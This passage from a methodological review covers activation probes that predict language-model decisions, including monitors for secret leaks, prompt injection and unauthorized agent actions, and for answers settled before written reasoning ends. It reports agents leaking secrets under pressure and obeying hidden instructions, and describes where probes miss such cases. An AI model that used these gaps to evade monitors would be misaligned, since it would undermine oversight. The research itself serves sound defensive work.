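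A weak classifier also makes the text baseline look worse than it should. In Sinha's study, naive Bayes, an older method of classifying text by its words, scored 0.793 against the probe's 0.853, and only the TF-IDF classifier closed the gap. Careless splitting of the data can make the text baseline look too strong. On Mistral-7B, TF-IDF beat the probe by 0.945 to 0.896 when examples of the same user task could appear in both the training and test sets. When each task was kept in one set, the probe won by 0.856 to 0.806.

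If a classifier that sees only the prompt's text predicts the model's choice as well as the probe does, the probe's score is no evidence that the model had already made its choice. The tie doesn't show that the probe relies on the words, though, because the model may have based its choice on the same cues that the classifier counts, and then both would predict the choice.

Two classifiers with nearly equal AUROCs can still catch different numbers of leaks at the same false-alarm rate. Raghav's probe caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls in the test episodes while flagging 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the target never gave in. The text classifier caught fewer at the same flag rate. That difference may be reason enough to read activations when the goal is to stop leaks.

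Sometimes a probe clearly outperforms a classifier that sees only the prompt's words. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the best word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than the probe. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests written with misleading surface cues. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a word-counting classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the type of capability. Both results are good evidence that the model has processed more than the request's vocabulary. But the labels describe the request, so neither result concerns what the model decided to do.

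For models that reason in writing, a probe's advantage over a text classifier can depend on when it is measured. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes beat a TF-IDF classifier only modestly before the reasoning but substantially after it.

### Comparing the probe with the model's own confidence

The model's output probabilities are another source of predictions that requires little compute. Two common measures of confidence are the probability of the most likely next token and entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. A probe meant to detect a particular choice may have learned to detect only the model's uncertainty.

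When the answer is the very next token, the baseline is the model's own probability for that token. If a model gives "No" a probability of 0.6 and the software samples at a temperature of 1, the model will write "No" in about 60% of rollouts. No probe can rank prompts better, on average, than that probability does, so a probe at the generation point adds nothing as a predictor. A probe is more interesting if it succeeds at an early layer or an earlier position, where the model has not yet produced its output.

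For other targets, the overlap can be large. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes to predict a model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Carmichael measured the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the loss. Carmichael then removed from both the part that the top token's probability and the activation vector's length could predict, and correlated what was left.

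On GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289, a drop of 44%. Across 14 models from six families, the average drop was 60.3%, and the largest was 75.8%. Also controlling for output entropy lowered GPT-2's correlation to 0.211.

The 60.3% figure may not hold for probes that read decisions. Loss is computed directly from the output probabilities, so it is unusually closely tied to confidence, and a probe for refusals or tool calls might overlap with confidence much less. The part that did not overlap with confidence was also useful. On question answering, a probe trained only on Wikipedia text caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a confidence monitor missed, while flagging 20% of cases.

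In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) compared a probe with both kinds of baseline on the same examples. They wrote families of four physics problems that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the answer. In one family, each problem asks for an object's kinetic energy and also gives the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly for all four floor areas, but the log-probability of the correct answer dropped by 1.03 between the smallest area and the largest. The researchers call a family sensitive if the log-probability drops by at least 0.5, meaning the probability falls by a factor of about 1.65. Half of the 140 labelled families were sensitive.

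A probe on the last prompt token, averaged over the four versions of a problem, predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier on the words reached 0.651, and one trained on the entropy of the next token reached 0.727. Mishra and colleagues resampled the families many times, scored the probe and the entropy classifier on each resample, and concluded that the two perform about equally well. Comparing the probe only with the word classifier would have made it look more useful than it is. Mishra and colleagues trained the entropy classifier on the sensitivity labels, as Raghav did with the word-counting classifier, and an untrained confidence threshold might have done worse.

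### Scoring within matched groups

Leaks in Raghav's episodes tend to happen early, so a rule could beat chance just by giving early calls a higher score. Suppose 4 of 10 calls leak in round 2, and 1 of 10 in round 10. The rule gives every call in round 2 a score of 1 and every call in round 10 a score of 0.

| Leaking call from | Non-leaking call from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Round 10 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 1 |
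| Round 2 | Round 2 | 4 × 6 = 24 | ½ (tie) |
| Round 10 | Round 10 | 1 × 9 = 9 | ½ (tie) |
| Round 10 | Round 2 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 0 |

The AUROC is (36 + 12 + 4.5)/75 = 0.70, although the rule uses no information specific to any individual call. Among calls from the same round, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Raghav therefore compares each call only with calls from the same scenario and round, and averages the results:

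AUROC = Σ n_g · AUROC_g / Σ n_g

where g is a group and n_g is the number of leaking calls in it. Any score that depends only on the scenario and the round gets exactly 0.5. All the AUROCs from Raghav's study given above use this formula.

Grouping can greatly change a result. On gpt-oss-20b, Jev had an AUROC of 0.86 over all calls together, but 0.40 within groups of calls from the same scenario and round. Leaks become more likely as the other agent applies more pressure, and Jev detected pressure. Calls in the same group face similar pressure, and Jev tended to rank the leaking call below the others. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.91 within groups.

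Mishra and colleagues found a smaller drop. They fixed a probe's weights and tested it on 15 newly written families. It scored 0.820 overall, but only 0.667 to 0.688 among families with the same type of irrelevant detail. In the original data, all the families that restated a quantity in different units were sensitive, compared with 53% of those that added an irrelevant value in the same units as the answer. A probe could therefore score well on a mixture of types by recognising the type. All three figures are rough because there were so few new families, but the within-type scores are closer to what the researchers wanted to measure.

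Matching reduces the usable data, because a group in which every call has the same outcome contributes nothing. Of the 1,825 Qwen3-32B test calls, 457 fell in groups with both outcomes. The groups should depend only on facts known before the decision. Grouping calls by reply length, for example, would sort them partly by what the model had decided to write.

A matched group can still contain a cue that predicts the leak. Targets often leak the secret right after reading the file that holds it, and a flag for whether the latest input is that file scored 0.83 within groups on Qwen3-32B. Among calls that came right after such a read, the probe still scored 0.85, so it was also using something other than this cue.

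The probe predicted leaks only a short way ahead. It scored 0.75 when Raghav retrained it to predict whether the next call would leak, but 0.53 when the target was whether the episode would ever leak. On gpt-oss-20b, the file-read flag predicted leaks on the next call about as well as the probe did.

For agents under attack, *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) recommends comparing repeated runs from the same state, which is an even closer match. This comparison can only test a probe that reads text written after the runs branch.

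### Changing one fact

Researchers can write pairs of prompts that differ in one fact instead of searching for similar prompts. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) did this for unauthorized actions, such as exporting data without permission. Each of their 24 task templates has two versions that are identical until the agent reads a policy line, message or ticket that allows the action in one and forbids it in the other. They ran four open-weight models on these tasks and compared scores only within the same model and template.

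They say that internal states forecast violations before the agent acts, a stronger claim than Sinha's or Raghav's. Before the decisive fact appeared, every method performed at chance (0.48 to 0.51), as expected when the two versions are identical. Just after it appeared, the probe predicted a later violation with an AUROC of 0.580, compared with 0.546 for a trained text classifier and 0.551 for a language model that read the agent's history and reasoning. The probe's lead was statistically reliable, but an AUROC of 0.580 is too low to be of much use.

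All three did much better after the agent had written its reasoning, just before the tool call. How they compared depended on the negative examples.

| Violations compared with | Probe | Text classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| The same action when authorized | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Both | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

The probe was best at distinguishing a violation from unrelated actions, which is the easier comparison for a probe because recognising the type of action is enough. In the matched comparison, where only the authorization differs, both text methods beat the probe. They had an obvious cue, since the text includes a statement of the permission.

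Fayyazi and colleagues used the probe as a gate that intervened when its score was high, and this helped prevent violations. A gate based on the reasoning monitor prevented about as many violations at the decision, but the probe needed roughly a billionth of the monitor's computation. The lower computation is a good reason to use the probe, but these results aren't evidence that the activations reveal a decision hidden from the text.

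Changing one fact in a prompt can also show what doesn't affect a probe's score. Raghav took saved calls in which Qwen3-32B leaked the secret, replaced the rule against sharing with one that permits it, and scored the new prompts. The median change in the probe's score was 0.00. These prompts still contained the model's earlier refusals, so Raghav also ran new episodes under the permissive rule. Right after the model had read the secret, the probe flagged 98% of forbidden disclosures and 97% of permitted ones. In other cases, it flagged 19 of 31 forbidden disclosures (61%) and 24 of 73 permitted ones (33%).

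The probe therefore mostly detects that a disclosure is coming, whether or not the rules allow it. The remaining difference could come from the pressure on the target, because nobody had to pressure it when sharing was allowed. Raghav leaves open whether the probe reads a decision to write the secret or the situation that leads to that decision.

A scrambled version of the attack is a useful control for probes that detect attacks. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) studies hidden instructions shown to agents that operate a computer. Its probe separated these instructions from clean examples with an AUROC of 0.998, but its AUROC against a scrambled control was 0.489, about chance. The probe seems to have responded to something unusual being on the screen.

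If the two classes come from different versions of a prompt, one can also test whether the activations reveal which version was used. Yen trained a probe to distinguish two versions of an instruction, using claims where the model had behaved correctly under both. At one layer, this control probe scored 0.86, close to the 0.91 for the behaviour Yen wanted to detect. The behaviour probe may therefore have been partly detecting the difference in instructions.

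### Working out one option from the other

A probe can also infer its target from the model's choice. Sion asked whether the activations before a choice reveal which route the model will reject. In the map problems described earlier, Gemma 4 31B picks one of two routes by answering A or B. Sion first planned to probe for the end point of the rejected route. But in all 300 pilot problems, that end point had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any route.

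The probe had to identify the second place along the rejected route from six candidates. The problems came in pairs with different rejected routes, and a pair counted only if the probe got both right. Random guessing would succeed on about 2.8% of pairs (1/6 × 1/6). On 293 test pairs, the probe succeeded on 2.0%, while a baseline given seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

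Sion later found that the same probe couldn't reliably identify even places the prompt named outright, so the failure doesn't show that the model lacked a representation of the rejected route. The probe represented each candidate by the starting vectors of its label, which contain no information about the map. Replacing these with activations recorded where the prompt mentions each place raised the score on development pairs to about 0.69.

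The probe could have reached this better score without reading anything about the rejected route. Only two places lie two steps from the start, one on each route, so a probe can find the one on the chosen route and then pick the other. A control that did this succeeded on 0.818 of pairs, more than the probe did.

Sion then redesigned the maps to rule out this kind of elimination. Each rejected route now splits into a branch that leads to a reward and a branch that is a dead end. The two problems in each pair swap the branches but keep the model's choice and the list of candidates the same. The swap comes after the candidate mentions that the probe uses, so the causal mask guarantees that the candidates' activations are identical in both problems.

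A method given only the choice and the candidates has the same input for both problems, so it must give the same answer to both. The correct answers differ, so it can be right on at most one, and its accuracy can't exceed 0.5. A probe that reliably beats 0.5 must be using the activation just before the choice, which depends on the changed part of the prompt. Even then, the activation might reflect only the changed rule, without the model having followed the rejected route.

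Sion's probe scored 0.521, which is not significantly above 0.5 (p = 0.18). This negative result is more informative than the earlier one because the probe passed two sensitivity tests. It identified a place on the chosen route among twelve candidates with 0.886 accuracy, and the continuation of the chosen route with 0.756 accuracy. When the changed rules came before the candidates were mentioned, it scored 0.703 on the rejected route, but the limit of 0.5 doesn't apply there because the candidates' activations differ too.

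Paired designs also need the right chance level. A probe with no information gets both problems right half the time if its two guesses always differ, not a quarter of the time, as Sion first assumed. Sion corrected this before collecting the data by scoring each problem separately and comparing the result with 0.5.

### Testing on unseen scenarios

A probe can pass the earlier checks by learning details that occur only in its training scenarios, such as the name of a file. Keeping variants of the same problem together in either the training set or the test set is not enough to catch this. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses probes to detect errors, and keeping variants together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. The paper also reports a harder test, in which the probe is trained on four types of error and tested on a fifth.

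Raghav's development results come from a similar design. The probe was trained on five scenarios and tested on the sixth, and it scored 0.96 on average across all six choices of test scenario. It had not memorised a particular secret or file, but all six scenarios share one task template, so they may also share cues. The text classifier scored 0.93 in the same test, so transfer to a new scenario does not prove that a probe detects anything beyond the prompt's wording.

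The probe that scores best on familiar data may transfer badly to new data. Sinha trained probes on one kind of attack and tested them on four other attack templates and on a separate set of travel tasks.

| Method | Original data | Other attack templates | Travel tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.853 | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| Centroid probe | 0.763 | 0.756 | 0.837 |
| TF-IDF classifier | 0.855 | 0.794 | 0.717 |

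The centroid probe compares an activation with the average activation of each class. Although cruder than the logistic probe, it scored almost as well on the new attack templates as on the original ones, while the logistic probe fell close to chance. The logistic probe had probably fitted details of the original attack. The two new test sets contained only 33 and 15 successful attacks, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Sinha also chose the centroid probe as the main probe after seeing these results. TF-IDF did best on the new templates and the centroid probe did best on the travel tasks, so neither the prompt's words nor the activations were consistently the better predictor.

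Fayyazi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.81 on categories of unauthorized action that were absent from training. They believe the probe detects whether the agent regards an action as unauthorized. A test on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of hidden instructions, fits this explanation. The attacker there signs the instructions in the user's name, so the agent can take them for a genuine request, and the original probe did not fire when agents carried them out. A probe that detected the decision to act should have fired, since the agents did decide to act. After the researchers refitted the original probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it separated obeying the hidden instructions from harmless actions with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98.

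## Reading a decision while the model reasons in writing

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, both the prompt and the written reasoning could explain a probe's score. Reading this text respects causal order because it comes before the final answer, but it may already contain that answer. In Kirin's audit, 56% of the texts stated the correct conclusion before the official answer line.

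Reasoning that has not yet reached the answer can also mislead a probe. Suppose a model is working out who took a key and writes: "Ann was abroad, so consider Bob. Bob has no car, which leaves Carol. Answer: Carol."

| Position | Candidates already written | Candidate about to be written | Eventual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the first "Bob" | Ann | Bob | Carol |
| Just before the first "Carol" | Ann, Bob | Carol | Carol |
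| Just before "Carol" on the answer line | Ann, Bob, Carol | Carol | Carol |

The second row is the generation point. A probe that outputs "Carol" there may be reading a settled answer or only the next word. By the third row, it could also be copying a name from the text. The three possibilities can be distinguished only at the first position.

### Two targets at one position

Han and colleagues use positions like the one in the first row for a method they call emission-controlled dual-target probing. They train two probes of the same kind on the same activations. One predicts the next candidate the model will mention (M), and the other predicts the model's final answer (F). Both probes read activations at the token just before the model mentions a wrong candidate, so M and F always differ.

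Han and colleagues' main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B reasoned in writing and answered correctly in 98.7% of 1,040 rollouts. The researchers kept only the correct rollouts in which the model mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one. They took one position from each, just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, which gave 353 positions.

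The candidates change from puzzle to puzzle, so the probe compares the activation with a vector for each candidate:

s_k = (Ux)·(Va_k)

Here x is the normalised activation, a_k is the model's own representation of candidate k, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce x and a_k to four numbers each. The probe picks the candidate with the highest score.

The two targets need separate chance levels. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next mention is never the right answer at these positions, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would already succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. The gap between the targets is

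gap = [accuracy on M − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on F − average of 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B this is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or 0.696 when computed from the unrounded values. The 95% interval is 0.648 to 0.744 and does not account for variation from retraining the probes.

| Model and task | Positions | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
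| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

These probes read layer 32, the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B. The activation there has to produce the next token, so a strong signal for the next mention is expected. But the pattern already appears at layer 20, where the scores were 0.906 and 0.212. At layer 16, neither target was readable.

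The low score for the final answer might also mean that the probe is too weak to find it. To test this, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the right candidate's vector to every activation, then retrained the probe. Its accuracy on the final answer was 0.975 at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth and 0.249 at a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 on the unmodified activations. So the probe would have picked up even a faint signal of this form, but the test can't rule out that the model represents its answer in some other form. On Logical Deduction, the probe missed the planted signal at a tenth of full strength (0.177), so its low score there is much weaker evidence.

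These results change how one should read a curve that seems to show a decision forming. Han and colleagues aligned the DecisionDepth rollouts at the point where the conclusion first names the answer. Accuracy on the final answer was 0.182 sixteen tokens before that point, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. A probe that reads only the next word would produce the same rise, so the rise alone doesn't show that the model decides in the last few tokens.

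The low score for the final answer may, however, only mean that the model hadn't worked out the answer yet when it first mentioned a wrong candidate. DecisionDepth seems to require written reasoning, since Llama-3.1-8B was at chance when it had to answer immediately. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an upcoming word can hide a decision the model has already made. But the probe recovered a candidate with 97% accuracy when that candidate was not the model's answer, so being able to read a candidate from the activations doesn't establish that the model has decided on it.

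Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found that probes could also read the answer only late on other tasks that need several steps. In one task, the model must say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. On a model they had trained for such tasks, a probe's accuracy stayed near 50% while the model counted, and passed 90% only after the last digit. On easier tasks, they found an early but coarse signal of the answer, which they attribute to pattern matching.

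### When the eventual answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues also report a contrasting case. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and let it reason privately before answering. This time the probe used attention over all the reasoning so far. M was the first option letter the model referred to in the next 64 tokens, and they used every position where M differed from the final answer.

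The probes could read both the next letter and the final answer, but the final answer was much easier. At layer 22, over 467 questions, the next-letter probe beat a constant guess by 0.230 and the final-answer probe beat it by 0.628. The gap is partly because the final answer stays the same throughout a rollout while the next letter keeps changing. The final-answer probe still did better when each score was rescaled by the largest possible improvement over a constant guess.

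Two further results are fairly good evidence that the probe reads the model's own answer. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was not just solving the questions. It also beat the constant guess by 0.402 at positions before the reasoning had referred to any option by letter. However, the model could have discussed an option's content before using its letter, so the text may already have revealed a preference at those positions.

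Han and colleagues could not establish why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed together. They tried to separate the effects of these changes by crossing two models with two tasks. On DecisionDepth, the new probes for the next mention failed to train properly, and the researchers rightly did not count this as evidence that the information was missing. On MMLU, an exploratory run with Qwen3.5-4B favoured the final answer by 0.356 at layer 19. The same model had favoured the next mention on DecisionDepth, so the choice of model probably isn't the whole explanation.

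They also tried steering the model to test whether it uses the signal. In a check of the method, steering changed none of 400 answers at the place where it should have worked, so they draw no causal conclusion from it.

The way a probe is trained can reverse a result even when the activations stay the same. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a standard confidence probe missed 81% of the failures where one step had ruined the reasoning and 47% of those where another attempt would have succeeded. A probe trained differently on the same activations missed more of the second kind than the first.

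The chance level for the next mention is likely to cause problems for anyone applying the dual-target method to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Models tend to discuss the options in order, so a probe can often guess which letter comes next. With a distilled DeepSeek model, a probe trained on shuffled next-letter labels still scored 0.426, where chance was a third, and Han and colleagues drew no conclusion about that model.

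### Forcing an early answer

The strongest claims of early commitment come from studies that compare a probe with what the model would answer if it had to stop. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). At many points in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final choice among four options in three ways:

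- An attention probe reads the activations up to that point. They trained it on randomly chosen prefixes so that it would work at any length.
- Forced answering cuts the reasoning off, inserts the marker that ends it and the opening of an answer, and compares the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and names the option the model seems to favour. Its instructions forbid it to solve the question itself and tell it to reply "N/A" when the text shows no leaning.

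On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, well before the monitor could predict the model's choice. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps reasoning in writing after its answer is already readable. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

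The contrast compares how fast each method's accuracy rises. A value near 0 means each stretch of reasoning improved the two methods' accuracy about equally.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

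The difference between easy and hard questions is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

In one MMLU example, about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe has more than 90% confidence in option B from the first step. DeepSeek-R1 then writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence doesn't change.

Accuracy depends heavily on the type of probe. Averaged over all positions, the attention probe was 88.0% accurate on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers, while a linear probe on single tokens reached 31.9%. An attention probe trained on random labels got 28.2%, so the extra capacity alone doesn't explain the result. Boppana and colleagues infer that the model doesn't carry its answer at every token. That fits the DecisionDepth results, where a single token mostly revealed the upcoming word. The difference in probes may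 also partly explain why Han and colleagues got opposite results on MMLU.

But an attention probe can also put its weight on the token where the reasoning states the answer, so its later scores include text leakage. Only the early scores, from before the monitor catches up with the probe, are evidence about a hidden commitment.

The early gap between the probe and the monitor also needs careful interpretation, because the monitor may not use its own knowledge of the subject and so has no evidence before the reasoning starts. The probe has no such restriction and, like Ashok and May's probe, may do well partly by detecting which option is correct. A monitor allowed to solve the question might do nearly as well. The forced answers are better evidence because they come from the model itself. They show that it could have given the same answer without the rest of the reasoning, though it might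 still have changed its answer if it had found a reason to while reasoning.

Expressions of doubt give some further support. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never fell below it. Changes of course, such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", occurred 0.020 times per step in those responses and 0.045 times per step in the others. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that the expressed doubt is genuine. But the probe also reads those words, so the written doubt may itself have lowered the probe's confidence. They also tested whether the probe's output shifted just before or just after such moments, and the results varied between models and datasets.

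None of this matters much for saving computation. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a shorter account of the same work, reports saving 33% of the tokens on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. It also explains that its use of "performative" does not mean the model is deceiving anyone.

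### Looking for the sentence that settles the answer

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* applies forced answering after every sentence of the reasoning. It cuts the reasoning there, adds "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the model's answer and its confidence in that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence.

Suppose the confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning and 0.25, 0.30, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90 after each of five successive sentences. The largest rise, 0.55, comes with the third sentence, so that sentence is the boundary. Every sentence can also be labelled using a threshold halfway between the first and last values, which here is also 0.55. A sentence is labelled "no guess" if the confidence after it is below the threshold. If the confidence is above the threshold, the label is "final guess" when the model's answer at that point matches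 the one it gives after all the reasoning, and "mid-guess" when it doesn't.

Every piece of reasoning has a largest rise in confidence, so the definition would find a boundary even if confidence grew steadily. The evidence that the change is abrupt is that the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest for gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems. The boundary came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

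The study calls the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems and then forced an answer. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after. When they changed half of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

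This comparison is somewhat biased toward the conclusion, because the model still had the intact earlier reasoning when the later part was corrupted, but had no later part to use in the other condition. Changing half of the later numbers alters 28% of the answers, so the later text can still affect the answer. The researchers warn that the added sentence pushes the model to commit to an answer, so their results concern what it would answer if forced.

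Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of computation, so they trained a probe to predict the labels from activations. It reads the last token of each sentence, and a mask limits it to the w most recent sentences:

α_ij ∝ exp(q·h_j) if i − w < j ≤ i, and 0 otherwise

c_i = Σ_j α_ij W_v h_j

z_i = ReLU([c_i, W_l h_i])

prediction = softmax(W_o z_i)

Here h_j is the normalised activation at the end of sentence j, and the weights α_ij add up to one. The vector q and the matrices W are learned. The first two lines compute a weighted average over the window. The third line places this average next to the current sentence's activation and sets negative values to zero. The last line turns the result into probabilities for the three labels. With w = 3, the probe at sentence 10 reads sentences 8, 9 and 10, so it can run while the model is still writing.

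The researchers trained the probe on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and tested it on that set and three others. They counted a detection if the probe indicated a final guess at the boundary or up to two sentences later.

| Model | Detected, MATH-500 | Too early, MATH-500 | Detected, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 69–97% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 16% | 98–99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 78–98% |

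The mask preserves causal order by hiding later sentences from the probe, but the answer may already be written in the sentence the probe has reached. If sentence 10 is "So x = 70", the probe reads the full stop after "70", and a sentence that states a result is an obvious place for confidence to jump. In the study, stopping at the probe's signal works clearly better than stopping at a fixed fraction of the reasoning, which shows that the probe adapts to each text. A classifier given only the text of the same sentences would show whether the probe needs the activations to do this.

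The study also concludes that the position of the boundary depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The choice of examples could explain much of this disagreement. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* leaves out every problem that the model answers correctly without reasoning, and the answers to those problems should be readable from the start.

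### Sorting cases by nearby words

To check whether a probe is reading words in the reasoning, one can sort its predictions by nearby words. Jo (2026) did this with a single question in *Committed Before Reasoning*. A user wants to get a car washed 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Across 210 rollouts, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no recommendation in the other 6.

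Jo didn't train a probe but used an activation oracle, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions about activations inserted into it. The oracle's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. On activations that included the written recommendation to walk, it got 2 of 16 cases right when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give, and 11 of 16 when Jo asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive.

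Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 rollouts (68%), compared with 17% of the time on activations from unrelated prompts. Jo then sorted 110 readings, all taken before the recommendation, by which of the two words appeared within 25 tokens.

| Words nearby | Oracle's answers |
|---|---|
| Only "walk" | "walk" in 12 of 13 |
| Only "drive" | "drive" in 3 of 6 |
| Both | "walk" in 52 and "drive" in 20 of 89 |

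The first row looks like text leakage, and Jo accepts that readings with only one of the words nearby can't be interpreted individually. The last row has most of the data. Readings from one rollout are not independent, so Jo compared majority answers. With both words nearby, the majority answer was "walk" in 15 of 22 rollouts, compared with 1 of 8 unrelated prompts (p = 0.01). The words inside the five-token stretch that the oracle read don't explain the result either, because the oracle answered "walk" for only 2 of the 8 stretches that contained "walk".

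Sorting passages by the words they contain can't remove the effect of their meaning, because a passage can mention both walking and driving while arguing for walking. The question also suggests walking because the distance is so short, and the unrelated prompts contain no similar hint. A closer control would put the car wash ten miles away and keep everything else the same.

The rollouts that ended in "drive" are the most puzzling. In 5 of 6, the oracle answered "walk" immediately before the model recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. But the activation at that position should already favour the words that come next, as it did in the DecisionDepth experiments. It seems at least as likely that the oracle detected how strongly the question suggests walking and missed the model's choice. Six rollouts and one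 layer are too few to settle this, and Jo describes the results as preliminary.

The study also shows that cutting responses short can distort the labels. In a first run, Jo capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and private reasoning appeared to reduce the error rate to as low as 45% in some conditions. Most of the missing wrong answers were responses that the cap had cut off mid-reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the error rate was between 85% and 100% in every condition.

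### Following the signal through the reasoning

*Why2Speak* finds that a model's decision becomes readable only late in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and has to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used the words of the conversation. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

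The researchers also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide without reasoning. On that version, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier. The method can therefore detect a decision at the prompt when the model is about to announce one, which makes the low score for the reasoning model more convincing.

The jump at the end is harder to interpret. The text classifier saw only the conversation, while the probe's activations could also carry what the model had written in its reasoning. If the model states its conclusion in the last quarter, that alone would produce the jump. The researchers make this point about a related probe that reads the model's reason for speaking, but it applies equally to the decision probe. The right comparison would be a classifier trained on the reasoning up to each position. The early result also depends on the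 data. It comes from 196 short reconstructed conversations, but on full conversations the probe did modestly better than the text classifier even before the reasoning began.

Instead of choosing a few positions, one can run the probe at every token and study the whole curve. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, call this curve a probe trajectory. They used it on seven reasoning models to predict harmful responses and wrong answers to mathematics problems. At each token t, a small network has turned the activations so far into vectors z_1 to z_t, and the probe keeps the largest value in each dimension:

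z̄_t = max(z_1, …, z_t)

This uses nothing after t. The values can only grow, but the final classifier can give some of them negative weights, so its prediction can still fall.

A probe on the latest token alone gave a very unstable curve, moving by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Its average AUROC for harmful responses was 0.720, compared with 0.925 for maximum pooling and 0.913 for mean pooling. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported in the abstract of the conference version that mean pooling was close to random. The later results don't support that, so the advantage comes from pooling in general.

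They then summarised each curve by features such as its trend, its volatility and where it ends, and trained a second classifier on these. In the 34 of 112 combinations of model and data where the ordinary probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier's was 0.217 higher on average. Some of that gain was possible without a second classifier. On one dataset, the ordinary probe for a Gemma model scored 0.307, well below chance, so reversing its predictions would have given 0.693. The second classifier reached 0.802.

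These probes probably do not mainly read a decision to respond harmfully. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained some of them only to recognise harmful material in existing datasets, without information about what the model went on to do. For Qwen3-14B, such a probe predicted harmful responses with an AUROC of 0.959, almost as well as one trained on the model's own behaviour (0.972). Recognising harmful content in the prompt and the reasoning therefore seems to be enough to predict most harmful responses.

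Cases in which the reasoning and the response differ in harmfulness, which make up 3% to 12% of the total, are a better test because the reasoning text suggests the wrong answer. At a threshold that flags 5% of harmless responses, the ordinary probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% of these cases, with no significant difference between them.

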